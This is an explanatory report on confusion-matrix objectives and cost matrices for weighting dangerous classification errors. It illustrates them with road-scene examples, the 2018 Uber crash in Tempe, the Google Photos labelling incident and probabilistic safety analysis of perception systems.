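# Confusion-matrix objectives and the control of dangerous classification errors

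## What a classifier is trained to do and how its mistakes are counted

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label an email as spam or not spam, or a camera image as pedestrian, vehicle or background. The consequences of a mistake depend heavily on both the true class and the class the program chose. A car that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian brakes unnecessarily, while one that mistakes a pedestrian for empty road may not brake at all. Confusion-matrix objectives are methods for making a classifier account for this difference, either during training or when its output is turned into a decision. They all modify the same ordinary training procedure and rely on the same table of errors.

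### From an image to a prediction

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters. When the task is classification, its last layer produces one real number per class, the logit $z_k$. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything, so a further step, the softmax function, converts them into class probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

An image of a pedestrian might have logits of 2 for pedestrian, 0 for vehicle and 1 for background. Softmax takes their exponentials, 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and divides each by the sum, 11.11, to give class probabilities of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. A decision rule turns these probabilities into a predicted class or an action. The usual rule picks the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax preserves order.

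### Training with cross-entropy

The parameters start at more or less arbitrary values, and training adjusts them on examples whose true class is known. Each label takes the form of a one-hot vector $y$, with a 1 in the position of the true class and 0 everywhere else. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, compares this vector with the probabilities:

$$\ell = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k = -\log p_{\text{true}}$$

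Only the true class has a nonzero $y_k$, so the loss reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives that class. For the pedestrian image above, the loss is 0.41. It would be 0 if the probability were 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the gradient in two steps. Substituting the softmax into the loss gives $\ell = \log \sum_k e^{z_k} - z_{\text{true}}$, and differentiating with respect to any logit gives

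$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j$$

which is the predicted probability minus the one-hot label. For the pedestrian image the three values are −0.335, 0.090 and 0.245. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a training step pushes the pedestrian logit up and the other two down, background more than vehicle, because background holds more of the misplaced probability.

The logits cannot be adjusted directly, so the training program uses the chain rule to turn this gradient into one with respect to the network's parameters $w$. It draws a small batch of examples, averages their gradients into $g$, and updates $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is a small step size called the learning rate. It repeats this over the whole training set, usually many times.

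Cross-entropy is a good loss to use because its expected value is lowest only when the model's output equals the true conditional probabilities, a standard result restated in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). For example, if 30% of the images that look a certain way contain a pedestrian, the best output for such an image gives pedestrian a probability of 0.3. The result concerns an average over the whole population of inputs, and a real network trained on finite data only approximates it.

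### The confusion matrix

To count a trained classifier's mistakes, we run it on a test set of labelled examples not used in training. Suppose the test set has 1,000 road images, of which 100 show pedestrians, 300 show vehicles and 600 show only background, and two models each make 40 errors. Each model's confusion matrix shows which classes it confused, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class.

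Model A:

| True class | Predicted pedestrian | Predicted vehicle | Predicted background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Vehicle | 5 | 290 | 5 | 300 |
| Background | 0 | 10 | 590 | 600 |

Model B:

| True class | Predicted pedestrian | Predicted vehicle | Predicted background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 95 | 3 | 2 | 100 |
| Vehicle | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
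| Background | 30 | 5 | 565 | 600 |

Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, and every other cell records a specific confusion. The layout varies between papers. Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints*, put true classes in the rows, as this report does, while *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) puts predicted classes in the rows. A reader who assumes the wrong layout will mistake pedestrians classified as background for background classified as pedestrians.

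The counts can be scaled in two ways. Dividing every cell by the size of the test set gives joint shares, $C_{ij} = P(Y=i, \hat Y=j)$, the probability that a random case belongs to class $i$ and receives prediction $j$. The cells sum to 1, and each row sums to the prevalence of its class. Model A's share of pedestrians taken for background is 20/1,000, or 0.02. Dividing each row by its own total gives row-normalised rates, $C_{ij}/\sum_k C_{ik} = P(\hat Y=j \mid Y=i)$, and the same cell becomes 20/100, or 0.20. The rate measures how often the model takes a pedestrian for background, which the share can obscure when pedestrians are rare because it divides the errors by all cases.

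### Rates derived from the matrix

Accuracy is the sum of the diagonal shares, $\sum_i C_{ii}$, and is 96% for both models. The recall of a class is the proportion of true cases in its row that the classifier gets right. The precision of a class is the proportion of predictions in its column that are right.

Two further rates describe danger more directly. A miss, or false negative, is a dangerous case that the classifier labels harmless, and the miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of dangerous cases. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless case that the classifier labels dangerous, and the false-alarm rate divides by the number of harmless cases. With pedestrian as the dangerous class and background as the harmless one, the two models look like this:

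| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Pedestrian recall | 80% | 95% |
| Pedestrian precision | 94% (80 of 85) | 76% (95 of 125) |
| Miss rate (pedestrian taken for background) | 20% | 2% |
| False-alarm rate (background taken for pedestrian) | 0% | 5% |

The miss rate equals one minus recall when there are only two classes, but not necessarily when there are three. Model B fails to recognise five pedestrians, labelling two as background and three as vehicles. Whether those three should count as misses depends on what the car does next. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) models a car approaching a stretch of pavement that might hold a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The controller slows the car when the classifier outputs "object" and speeds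 it up when the classifier outputs "nothing". Mistaking a pedestrian for an object therefore leaves the car better able to stop than mistaking a pedestrian for empty pavement, though both errors lower pedestrian recall equally.

Accuracy is a worse guide when the dangerous class is rare. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) constructs a test set of 10,000 cases with 100 positives. A rule that labels every case negative has an accuracy of 99.0% on this set. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives, with 495 false alarms, has an accuracy of 94.9%. Ranking by accuracy would therefore select the rule over the screening model.

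Precision has a different weakness because it depends on the mix of classes. For the same classifier, with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, Baygin and colleagues computed a precision of 0.889 when half the cases are positive and 0.008 when one in a thousand is. Recall, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate don't change with the class mix as long as the kinds of cases within each class stay the same, though in real data they often don't.

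### Thresholds and the ROC curve

None of these rates belongs to the network alone, because they also depend on the decision rule. For a two-class question the rule is usually a threshold: flag a pedestrian whenever the pedestrian probability is at least $t$. Picking the more probable class amounts to $t = 0.5$. A lower threshold flags more images, so misses fall and false alarms rise, and no retraining is involved. Baygin and colleagues ran one set of scores at several thresholds on 2,000 constructed test cases, a tenth of them positive:

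| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.568 | 22.0% | 3.7% | 70.0% |
| 0.500 | 18.0% | 6.0% | 60.3% |
| 0.415 | 11.0% | 9.8% | 50.3% |
| 0.353 | 8.0% | 13.3% | 43.5% |
| 0.280 | 5.0% | 19.3% | 35.3% |

Each row is an operating point, a miss rate and false-alarm rate at which someone could run the classifier. Which row is best depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and the scores contain no information about that. In simulations by Badithela and colleagues, settings with higher recall and lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there was none.

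The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. A classifier that ranks cases at random gives the diagonal, and a better one gives a curve that bends towards the corner where recall is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The area is a convenient summary of ranking, but it includes many thresholds at which nobody would run the system.

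Changing a classifier's threshold only moves it along its curve. Lowering the pedestrian threshold, for example, can only add images to the pedestrian column. Model A labels five vehicles as pedestrians, and at a lower threshold it would still mislabel at least those five. Model B labels no vehicles as pedestrians, so it cannot be Model A at a lower threshold.

### Calibration

A threshold of 0.1 has a clear meaning only if about one in ten images with a pedestrian probability of 0.1 contains a pedestrian. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. For the predicted class, Guo and colleagues define it as $P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p$ for every $p$, where $\hat P$ is the probability attached to the prediction. Of 100 predictions made at 0.8, about 80 should be right. The common summary is expected calibration error, which is the average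 gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by bin size.

A classifier's calibration can change while its ranking stays the same. Baygin and colleagues multiplied the same 5,000 logits by 0.5, 1 and 2. All three versions had the same area under the ROC curve (0.825) and accuracy (76.9%), but their calibration errors were 0.106, 0.013 and 0.094.

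Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so training on it should produce calibrated probabilities, but in practice it often has not. Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were overconfident. Once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower the loss by pushing those probabilities closer to 1. It is then too confident on new cases, which it classifies less accurately. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that more recent image models are instead underconfident on data similar to their training data. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single fitted number, cut the calibration error of one of these models, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. When images were severely corrupted, though, recalibration sometimes made the probabilities worse.

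Most of these figures concern only the top prediction. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes this top-label calibration from the stronger requirement that the whole vector of probabilities be calibrated. The stronger requirement is the relevant one for dangerous errors. If a model gives an image 0.7 for background and 0.3 for pedestrian, a cautious driver needs the 0.3 to be right, but top-label calibration guarantees only the 0.7.

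### What accuracy and cross-entropy leave out

Accuracy is the sum of the diagonal entries of the confusion matrix, so it depends only on the total number of errors, not on which classes are confused. Narasimhan and colleagues write the corresponding loss as $1 - \sum_i C_{ii}$, which is the loss given by a cost matrix (a table of the harm done by each confusion) when every error is assigned a value of 1. If Model A labelled its 20 missed pedestrians as vehicles instead of background, its accuracy would still be 96%.

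The omission is harder to spot in cross-entropy because the loss works on probabilities. Suppose two outputs for a pedestrian image each give 0.2 to pedestrian, but one gives 0.7 to vehicle and 0.1 to background, while the other gives 0.1 to vehicle and 0.7 to background. The loss is $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$ in both cases. All the logits influence the loss through the softmax, as *MCEL* (2026) points out, and the gradients of the two outputs differ. The larger downward push is on vehicle in the first output and on background in the second. But the size of the push depends only on how much probability the wrong class holds, so swapping the names of the two wrong classes only swaps their gradient entries.

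Other standard losses for probabilities also lack this term. A scoring rule is proper if, on average, a forecaster does best by reporting the true probabilities. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) restates a 1979 theorem of Bernardo's that, with more than two classes, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule that uses just the probability of the actual outcome. The Brier score, the squared distance between the probabilities and the one-hot label, also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong classes, but not on which wrong class gets which share. It is 1.14 for both outputs above, where one wrong class has 0.7, and would be 0.96 if vehicle and background had 0.4 each.

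Dvora, Haba and Singer (2026) object in *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* that cross-entropy treats every misclassification as equally severe, even though calling a severe case of disease healthy does more harm than calling a mild case severe. The road example shows the same problem. If both models assign a probability of 0.9 to the true class whenever they are right and 0.05 whenever they are wrong, both have an average cross-entropy of 0.221, although Model A mistakes ten times as many pedestrians for empty road as Model B does.

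## Why some mistakes are worse than others

Models A and B each make 40 errors in 1,000 images and can have the same average cross-entropy, but anyone choosing between them for a car would choose Model B. The argument for building that preference into a classifier has four premises.

### The safety argument

Some errors will remain no matter how good the training is. If 30% of the images that look a certain way contain a pedestrian, a classifier that calls them all background will miss those pedestrians, and one that calls them all pedestrians will be wrong about the other 70%. More examples of the same kind don't help, because the images lack the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

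The harms of these errors differ by orders of magnitude. Braking for a shadow usually causes some discomfort and a delay of a few seconds, while driving on towards a person can kill them.

Different kinds of error also trade off against each other. A network with limited data or capacity has to use the same parameters for every image, so if it responds more readily to upright shapes, it will find more pedestrians but also mislabel more lamp posts. The trade-off is easiest to see with thresholds. On Baygin and colleagues' 2,000 test cases, lowering the threshold from 0.500 to 0.280 cut misses from 36 to 10 but raised false alarms from 108 to 348, or about nine extra false alarms for each miss avoided. A network large enough to fit every training example has no trade-off on those examples, but it still makes errors on new ones.

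The objective determines how many extra false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss. Accuracy counts all errors equally, so it rates the lower threshold much worse, with 358 errors against 144. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the lower threshold is much better, with a weighted total of 1,348 against 3,708.

A designer who doesn't weight mistakes by how bad they are is therefore still treating them all as equally bad. If a model's class probabilities were right, the weights would not have to enter during training, because the designer could apply any weights afterwards in the decision rule. Picking the most probable class, however, would again treat all mistakes as equally bad.

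### The cost matrix

A cost matrix $L$ is a table of these exchange rates. Its entry $L_{ij}$ is the harm of predicting class $j$ when the truth is $i$, in the same row and column order as the confusion matrix. With $C_{ij}$ as the joint share of cases in each cell, the expected harm per case is

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i \sum_j L_{ij}\, C_{ij}$$

Each term multiplies how bad a confusion is by how often it happens.

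Only the relative sizes of the costs matter when comparing classifiers, since doubling every cost doubles every classifier's expected harm. Adding a constant to a whole row of costs doesn't affect the comparison either. Row $i$ of the confusion matrix always sums to the prevalence of class $i$, so the constant adds the same amount to every classifier's total. The diagonal can therefore be zero even when a correct prediction has a cost, because subtracting that cost from every entry in its row leaves the extra harm of being wrong.

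*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) uses plus signs to grade the severity of all six possible confusions among pedestrian, vehicle and background in road scenes. Mistaking a pedestrian for background gets the most plus signs, because pedestrians have no protection in a collision. The paper doesn't give the grades numerical values, so the table below shows them beside illustrative costs that keep the same order.

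| True class | Predicted pedestrian | Predicted vehicle | Predicted background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0 | 10 (++) | 100 (++++) |
| Vehicle | 1 (+) | 0 | 30 (+++) |
| Background | 1 (+) | 1 (+) | 0 |

Model A misclassifies 20 pedestrians and 5 vehicles as background, 5 vehicles as pedestrians, and 10 pieces of background as vehicles. Its total harm is 20 × 100 + 5 × 30 + 5 + 10 = 2,165. Model B's total is 2 × 100 + 3 × 10 + 30 + 5 = 265. The expected harms per image are 2.165 for Model A and 0.265 for Model B.

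The numbers are invented, but the ranking of the two models doesn't depend on them. If the three mildest confusions keep a cost of 1, Model A's total exceeds Model B's by

$$18\,L_{\text{ped}\to\text{back}} + 5\,L_{\text{veh}\to\text{back}} - 3\,L_{\text{ped}\to\text{veh}} - 20$$

which is positive for any costs that follow the order of the plus signs. Often an order is not enough. Choosing between the thresholds of 0.500 and 0.280 requires knowing whether a miss is more or less than about nine times as bad as a false alarm, and no number of plus signs will settle that.

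The totals also depend on the mix of images. If pedestrians appeared in 1% of images instead of 10%, with background making up the difference and the error rates within each class unchanged, the expected harms would fall to about 0.37 and 0.06.

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) presents a more recent severity matrix, for confusions among the 43 traffic signs of a German dataset. It uses failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail and rates each one for likelihood and severity. Each confusion gets a severity level from 0 to 2. Mistaking a pedestrian-crossing sign for a school-crossing sign is level 0, since both tell the driver to watch for people. Mistaking a 30 km/h limit for an 80 km/h limit is level 2. The matrix isn't symmetric. Mistaking a 60 km/h limit for "go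 right" is level 1, while the reverse is level 0. Levels 0, 1 and 2 score 0, 1 and 10 respectively. A classifier's risk is the sum, over all confusions, of score times joint share, which is the expected harm defined above.

Gao and colleagues then combined three networks by several kinds of vote and tested each vote on half of a 12,630-image test set. The most accurate vote was right 98.50% of the time and made 13 level-2 and 42 level-1 errors. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, had suggested its weights. A vote that gave more weight to networks with lower risk was right 98.40% of the time, with 11 level-2 and 24 level-1 errors. It made about six more errors, but its expected harm was lower, 0.021 compared with 0.027. The difference in dangerous errors is small, though, and on a second random split of the images both votes made 14 level-2 errors, so the risk-based vote did better only on the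 milder errors.

### A crash in Tempe

Any severity table depends on assumptions about how the rest of the system uses each label. In Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

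| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
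| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The car detected her early enough and tracked her until the crash, but never labelled her a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software used labels to predict movement. It gave an object in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane if the label was "vehicle" or "bicycle". It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and assumed it would stay where it was. The software also used an object's earlier positions to refine the prediction, but discarded them each time the label changed. Her label changed repeatedly, so the software kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road.

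Uber's concern about false alarms also contributed to the crash. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that the system would detect hazards that weren't there and make extreme manoeuvres. The design also ruled out emergency braking when it could soften a collision but not prevent it. In such cases Uber relied on the human operator, who had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The misclassifications were one of several causes, and an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash.

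After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay. The first change makes it less dangerous to label a pedestrian as a vehicle for half a second, although the confusion matrix is the same. Uber replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software. It reported that the car would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version contained other changes, so the replay cannot show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

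The costs in a cost matrix depend on both the classifier and the system around it, so redesigning that system can make them obsolete. Switching between labels caused much of the harm in Tempe, but a matrix that scores one image at a time has no entry for it.

### An insulting label

Some harmful errors cause no physical injury to measure, unlike the one in Tempe. In 2015 Google's new Photos app, which tags pictures automatically, labelled a Black software developer, Jacky Alciné, and a friend as gorillas, repeating an old racist slur. BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* noted that the app had also been tagging dogs as horses. Both errors count the same way in a confusion matrix, because each labels one species as another. Tagging dogs as horses was a nuisance, but Google apologised publicly for the gorilla label, which one of its executives described as high on his list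 of "bugs you 'never' want to see happen."

Google responded by no longer using the label. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) tested the app eight years later on a collection of 44 images. Searches for cats and kangaroos worked, but searches for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys found nothing, although the collection contained all of them. Google had emptied the confusion matrix's columns for these labels. The app could no longer label a person as a gorilla, but it also couldn't label gorillas correctly, so its recall for them was zero. A company spokesman said that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm." Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and supported the removal, gave a similar reason, weighing how often anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of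 getting it wrong.

There is good reason to distrust any particular penalty for an insult of this kind. Nobody could say how many unfindable zoo photographs would make up for it, and the people setting the penalty are unlikely to be the people the insult hurts. That is a weaker reason to prefer a uniform loss, which would penalize this error the same as tagging a dog as a horse. Where no finite penalty seems defensible, a designer can limit the error rate instead, or remove the label as Google did.

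A high penalty for confusing people with gorillas would probably not have been enough by itself. Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the training collection had contained too few photos of Black people. A penalty can only influence training through examples on which the model risks making the mistake, and those were the missing examples. A single "person" row in the confusion matrix would also have hidden the problem, because it averages a group on which the model does badly with a much larger group on which it does well.

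### From confusions to the chance of harm

Engineers can sometimes calculate how confusing one class with another affects the whole system, instead of guessing how harmful it is. Badithela and colleagues did this for their model car, which slows for an "object" and speeds up for "nothing". When the classifier outputs "pedestrian", the controller brings the car towards a stop just before the pedestrian.

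The calculation starts by fixing what is really on the pavement, say class $i$, and describing the car by its position and speed. In each state $s$ the classifier outputs label $j$ with the row-normalised rate $P(\hat Y = j \mid Y = i)$, and the controller $K$ moves the car to the next state, $K(s,j)$. Adding up the rates of all the labels that lead to the same next state gives a transition probability:

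$$P(s \to s') = \sum_{j:\,K(s,j)=s'} P(\hat Y = j \mid Y = i)$$

Together these probabilities form a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The requirements for the car are formulas in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". One requirement is that if there is a pedestrian, the car must stop in the cell just before the pedestrian's. A standard program then computes the probability that the chain satisfies each formula.

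One case is simple enough to do by hand. The classifier labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as an object with probability 2/15 and as nothing with probability 3/15. A car that starts at the top speed of 10 can stop in time only if it slows down at each of nine steps, for which either "pedestrian" or "object" will do, and then gets the label "pedestrian" at the last step. The probability is

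$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.09$$

The paper prints this result as 0.895, which is a misplaced decimal point.

The probability that the car stops in the right place depends heavily on which wrong label a pedestrian gets. With recall still at 10/15, the same formula gives a probability of 0.67 if every mislabelled pedestrian is labelled an object, but 0.02 if every one is labelled "nothing".

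The method assumes that each label is independent of the one before. But a classifier that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat in one video frame is likely to miss them in the next, so errors come in runs, and a probability calculated by assuming independence can be far off. The method also needs accurate error rates. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies a similar analysis to an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway. From 11,108 test samples, it estimates, for example, a 4.3% chance that the network reports one particular heading error as zero, based on 91 mistakes. Dangerous errors are often much rarer, which makes their rates harder to estimate. Model B took 2 of 100 pedestrians for background, and the usual 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) accounts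 for this uncertainty by using such intervals in the calculation instead of single estimates. If all the intervals contain the true rates, the resulting estimate of safety is not too optimistic.

### Speed and context

In the simulations by Badithela and colleagues, the car was generally less likely to stop for a pedestrian when its top speed was higher, because it had fewer steps in which to recover from an error. This suggests a more general objection to cost matrices, which is that harm depends on the situation as well as on the pair of classes.

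Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, a safety score for the perception systems of self-driving cars, use a formula that other researchers fitted to pedestrian accidents. It gives the probability that a pedestrian dies when a car travelling at speed $V$ hits them, where $A$ is the pedestrian's age:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,8.0941 - 0.0012V^2 - 0.0525A}}$$

If speed is in kilometres per hour, which gives plausible figures, a 30-year-old's risk of death is about 0.4% at 30 km/h, 3% at 50 km/h and 35% at 70 km/h. A 70-year-old's risk at 50 km/h is 19%. Speed alone can therefore change the cost of the same confusion by a factor of 80, which is nearly the ratio between the worst and mildest confusions in the illustrative costs.

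The *EPSM* score multiplies severity by a measure of urgency, which is close to 1 when a collision is one second away and close to 0 when it is four seconds away. In one simulated scene, the detector misses a car approaching from the left on a collision course. Over 28 frames, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds nearly everything else. Gamerdinger and colleagues chose this scene to show the difference and used artificial detectors. They note that ordinary and safety scores agree in most scenes.

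A cost matrix can account for some of this. If $L_{ij}$ is the average harm over all the situations in which a classifier makes that confusion, then the sum of $L_{ij}C_{ij}$ is its expected harm. But the average depends on the classifier. A new model might halve its missed pedestrians by detecting the distant ones and still miss those directly in front of the car. Its average harm per miss would then be higher than the old model's, so the old cost matrix would underestimate its expected harm. Splitting a class, for instance into pedestrians in the car's path and pedestrians elsewhere, reduces the problem. Giving each example its own cost also helps, but this requires knowing speeds and distances for the training data.

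### Where the numbers come from

Car makers already grade hazards under a safety standard, ISO 26262, which rates each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation comes up) and controllability (how easily a driver could avoid the harm). A fixed rule turns the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, so a single wrong rating can change the level. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on this kind of hazard analysis, found that the models commonly left out details such as road curvature or a slippery surface, and misjudged controllability.

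A failure analysis is a good source for ranking the costs of errors, but its levels are grades, not amounts of harm. The levels also include exposure, and the confusion matrix already counts how often each error occurs, so using the final level as the cost would partly count frequency twice. Gao and colleagues avoided this because they took only severity from their failure analysis and took likelihood from the confusion matrix.

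In medicine, the order of severity usually comes from clinical judgement. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) gives a weight of 1 to a confusion between similar conditions, at least 1 to a false alarm, and at least as much as a false alarm to a critical miss. Within that order, the user chooses the weights. Other weights are openly a matter of judgement, such as the 1, 5 and 25 that *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) assigns to a detour, a near miss and a collision.

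The seriousness of an error can depend more on what the system is used for than on the name of the class. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a misread date. The error is moderately serious in a search index, but it belongs in the most serious category when the date determines a filing deadline.

People's choices can also show how much worse one error is than another. Few people can readily say how many false alarms one missed pedestrian is worth, but choosing between two operating points is easier. Someone who is indifferent between the thresholds of 0.500 and 0.280 regards 26 fewer misses as worth 240 more false alarms, which implies that a miss is about nine times as bad as a false alarm (240/26). A clear preference for the lower threshold implies a ratio above nine, and choices between further pairs can narrow it down.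 The ratio depends on who is choosing. Passengers experience every needless stop, while misses harm pedestrians, so a company that asks only its customers will get a lower ratio than one that also asks pedestrians.

Error weights need testing, wherever they come from. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) weights the errors of AI voice agents at 10 for threats to life, 5 for financial loss or fraud, 4 for failures towards vulnerable customers, 2 for breaches of privacy and 1 for friction in the service. Many people would consider a life-threatening error more than ten times as bad as friction in the service. The number of systems that came out riskier than the study's comparison system varied across the nine sets of weights it tested, so a claim about which system is safer can depend on the weights as much as on the systems.

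### What an average can hide

Expected harm is an average, so many harmless cases can dilute it. If the test set for Model A also contained 9,000 pictures of empty road, all classified correctly, its expected harm would drop from 2.165 to 0.217 per image, but the model would still mistake the same 20 pedestrians for background. Total harm avoids this dilution but still allows errors to offset one another. At the illustrative costs, a model that eliminates 100 false alarms can mistake one more pedestrian for empty road and have the same total harm. Raising the cost of a miss increases the number of false alarms needed to offset it, but the offset remains possible.

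*EPSM* counters this within a single scene by weighting the worst errors sixteen times as heavily as ordinary ones, and the next most serious four times as heavily. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* keeps a weighted average for ranking and monitoring, but goes further by requiring both a separate critical-error rate and hard limits that a system must meet before it is accepted.

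A model can have a lower average cost than another and still exceed a limit on one type of error. Model B's total cost is about an eighth of Model A's, but if no more than 1% of pedestrians may be misclassified as background, both models fail, because the rate is 2% for Model B and 20% for Model A. Showing that a model meets such a limit takes a lot of data. Even a model that made no such error on the 100 test pedestrians could have a true rate of about 3%.

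## Turning costs into decisions

A cost matrix can be used to compare finished classifiers, as with Models A and B, or to choose the prediction for a single image. Choosing a prediction takes only a short calculation with the classifier's class probabilities and the costs in the matrix, without retraining.

### The prediction with the lowest expected cost

Let $p_i$ be the probability that an image belongs to class $i$. Predicting class $j$ does harm $L_{ij}$ if the truth is $i$, so the expected cost of that prediction is

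$$R(j) = \sum_i p_i L_{ij}$$

The minimum-expected-cost rule predicts the class with the smallest $R(j)$. If the probabilities are right, no other way of labeling the same images has a lower expected cost. The label on one image doesn't affect the cost of another, so minimizing $R$ for each image also minimizes its average over all images. When every error has a cost of 1, $R(j)$ is $1 - p_j$, and the rule picks the most probable class.

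With two classes the rule becomes a threshold. Suppose correct answers are free, a miss costs $c_{FN}$ and a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$, and let $p$ be the probability that the case is dangerous. Labelling it harmless has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$, and labelling it dangerous has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. The dangerous label is at least as cheap when

$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} \le p\,c_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge t^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

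Equal costs give the usual threshold of 0.5. If a miss costs 99 and a false alarm costs 1, the threshold is 0.01. LMU's *Cost-Sensitive Learning* lecture slides show that the same formula holds when correct answers also have costs, as long as $c_{FN}$ and $c_{FP}$ stand for the extra cost of being wrong.

With three classes, the expected cost of each decision has to be calculated with the full sum. The table below does this for an image with probabilities of 0.03 for pedestrian, 0.07 for vehicle and 0.90 for background, using the illustrative cost matrix for road scenes. Each cell is a probability times a cost.

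| True class | Probability | Predict pedestrian | Predict vehicle | Predict background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.03 | 0 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| Vehicle | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 | 2.10 |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Expected cost | | 0.97 | 1.20 | 5.10 |

The rule picks pedestrian at a probability of 3%, although background is 30 times as likely. On images like this one, it would be wrong about 32 times for each pedestrian it found. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs different costs, perhaps because the matrix left out the risk of a rear-end collision when the car brakes suddenly.

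No single threshold on the pedestrian probability reproduces these decisions. The pedestrian label has a lower expected cost than background whenever $101\,p_{\text{ped}} + 30\,p_{\text{veh}} > 1$. If the image certainly contains no vehicle, the pedestrian probability must exceed about 1%. If the vehicle probability is 2%, that threshold falls to about 0.4%, because choosing background now risks missing a vehicle as well as a pedestrian.

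### Which cost matrices make sense

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the standard account of this rule, treats predicting a class as acting as if that class were true. So a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The matrices below are transposed from Elkan's, which have predictions in the rows.

Elkan calls a two-class cost matrix reasonable if, for each true class, the wrong label costs more than the right one. If flagging a harmless image cost no more than passing it, and missing a dangerous image still cost more than flagging it, then flagging every image would minimize cost and no classifier would be needed.

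With more classes, a matrix can make one label useless while the others still work. This happens when every cost in that label's column is at least as high as the cost in the same row of one particular other column. Suppose the designer of the road matrix decides that mistaking a vehicle for a pedestrian does no harm, and changes that cost from 1 to 0. The pedestrian column becomes 0, 0, 1 and the vehicle column is 10, 0, 1. Predicting "pedestrian" now never has a higher cost than predicting "vehicle", so the rule never needs to output "vehicle", even for a lorry in plain view.

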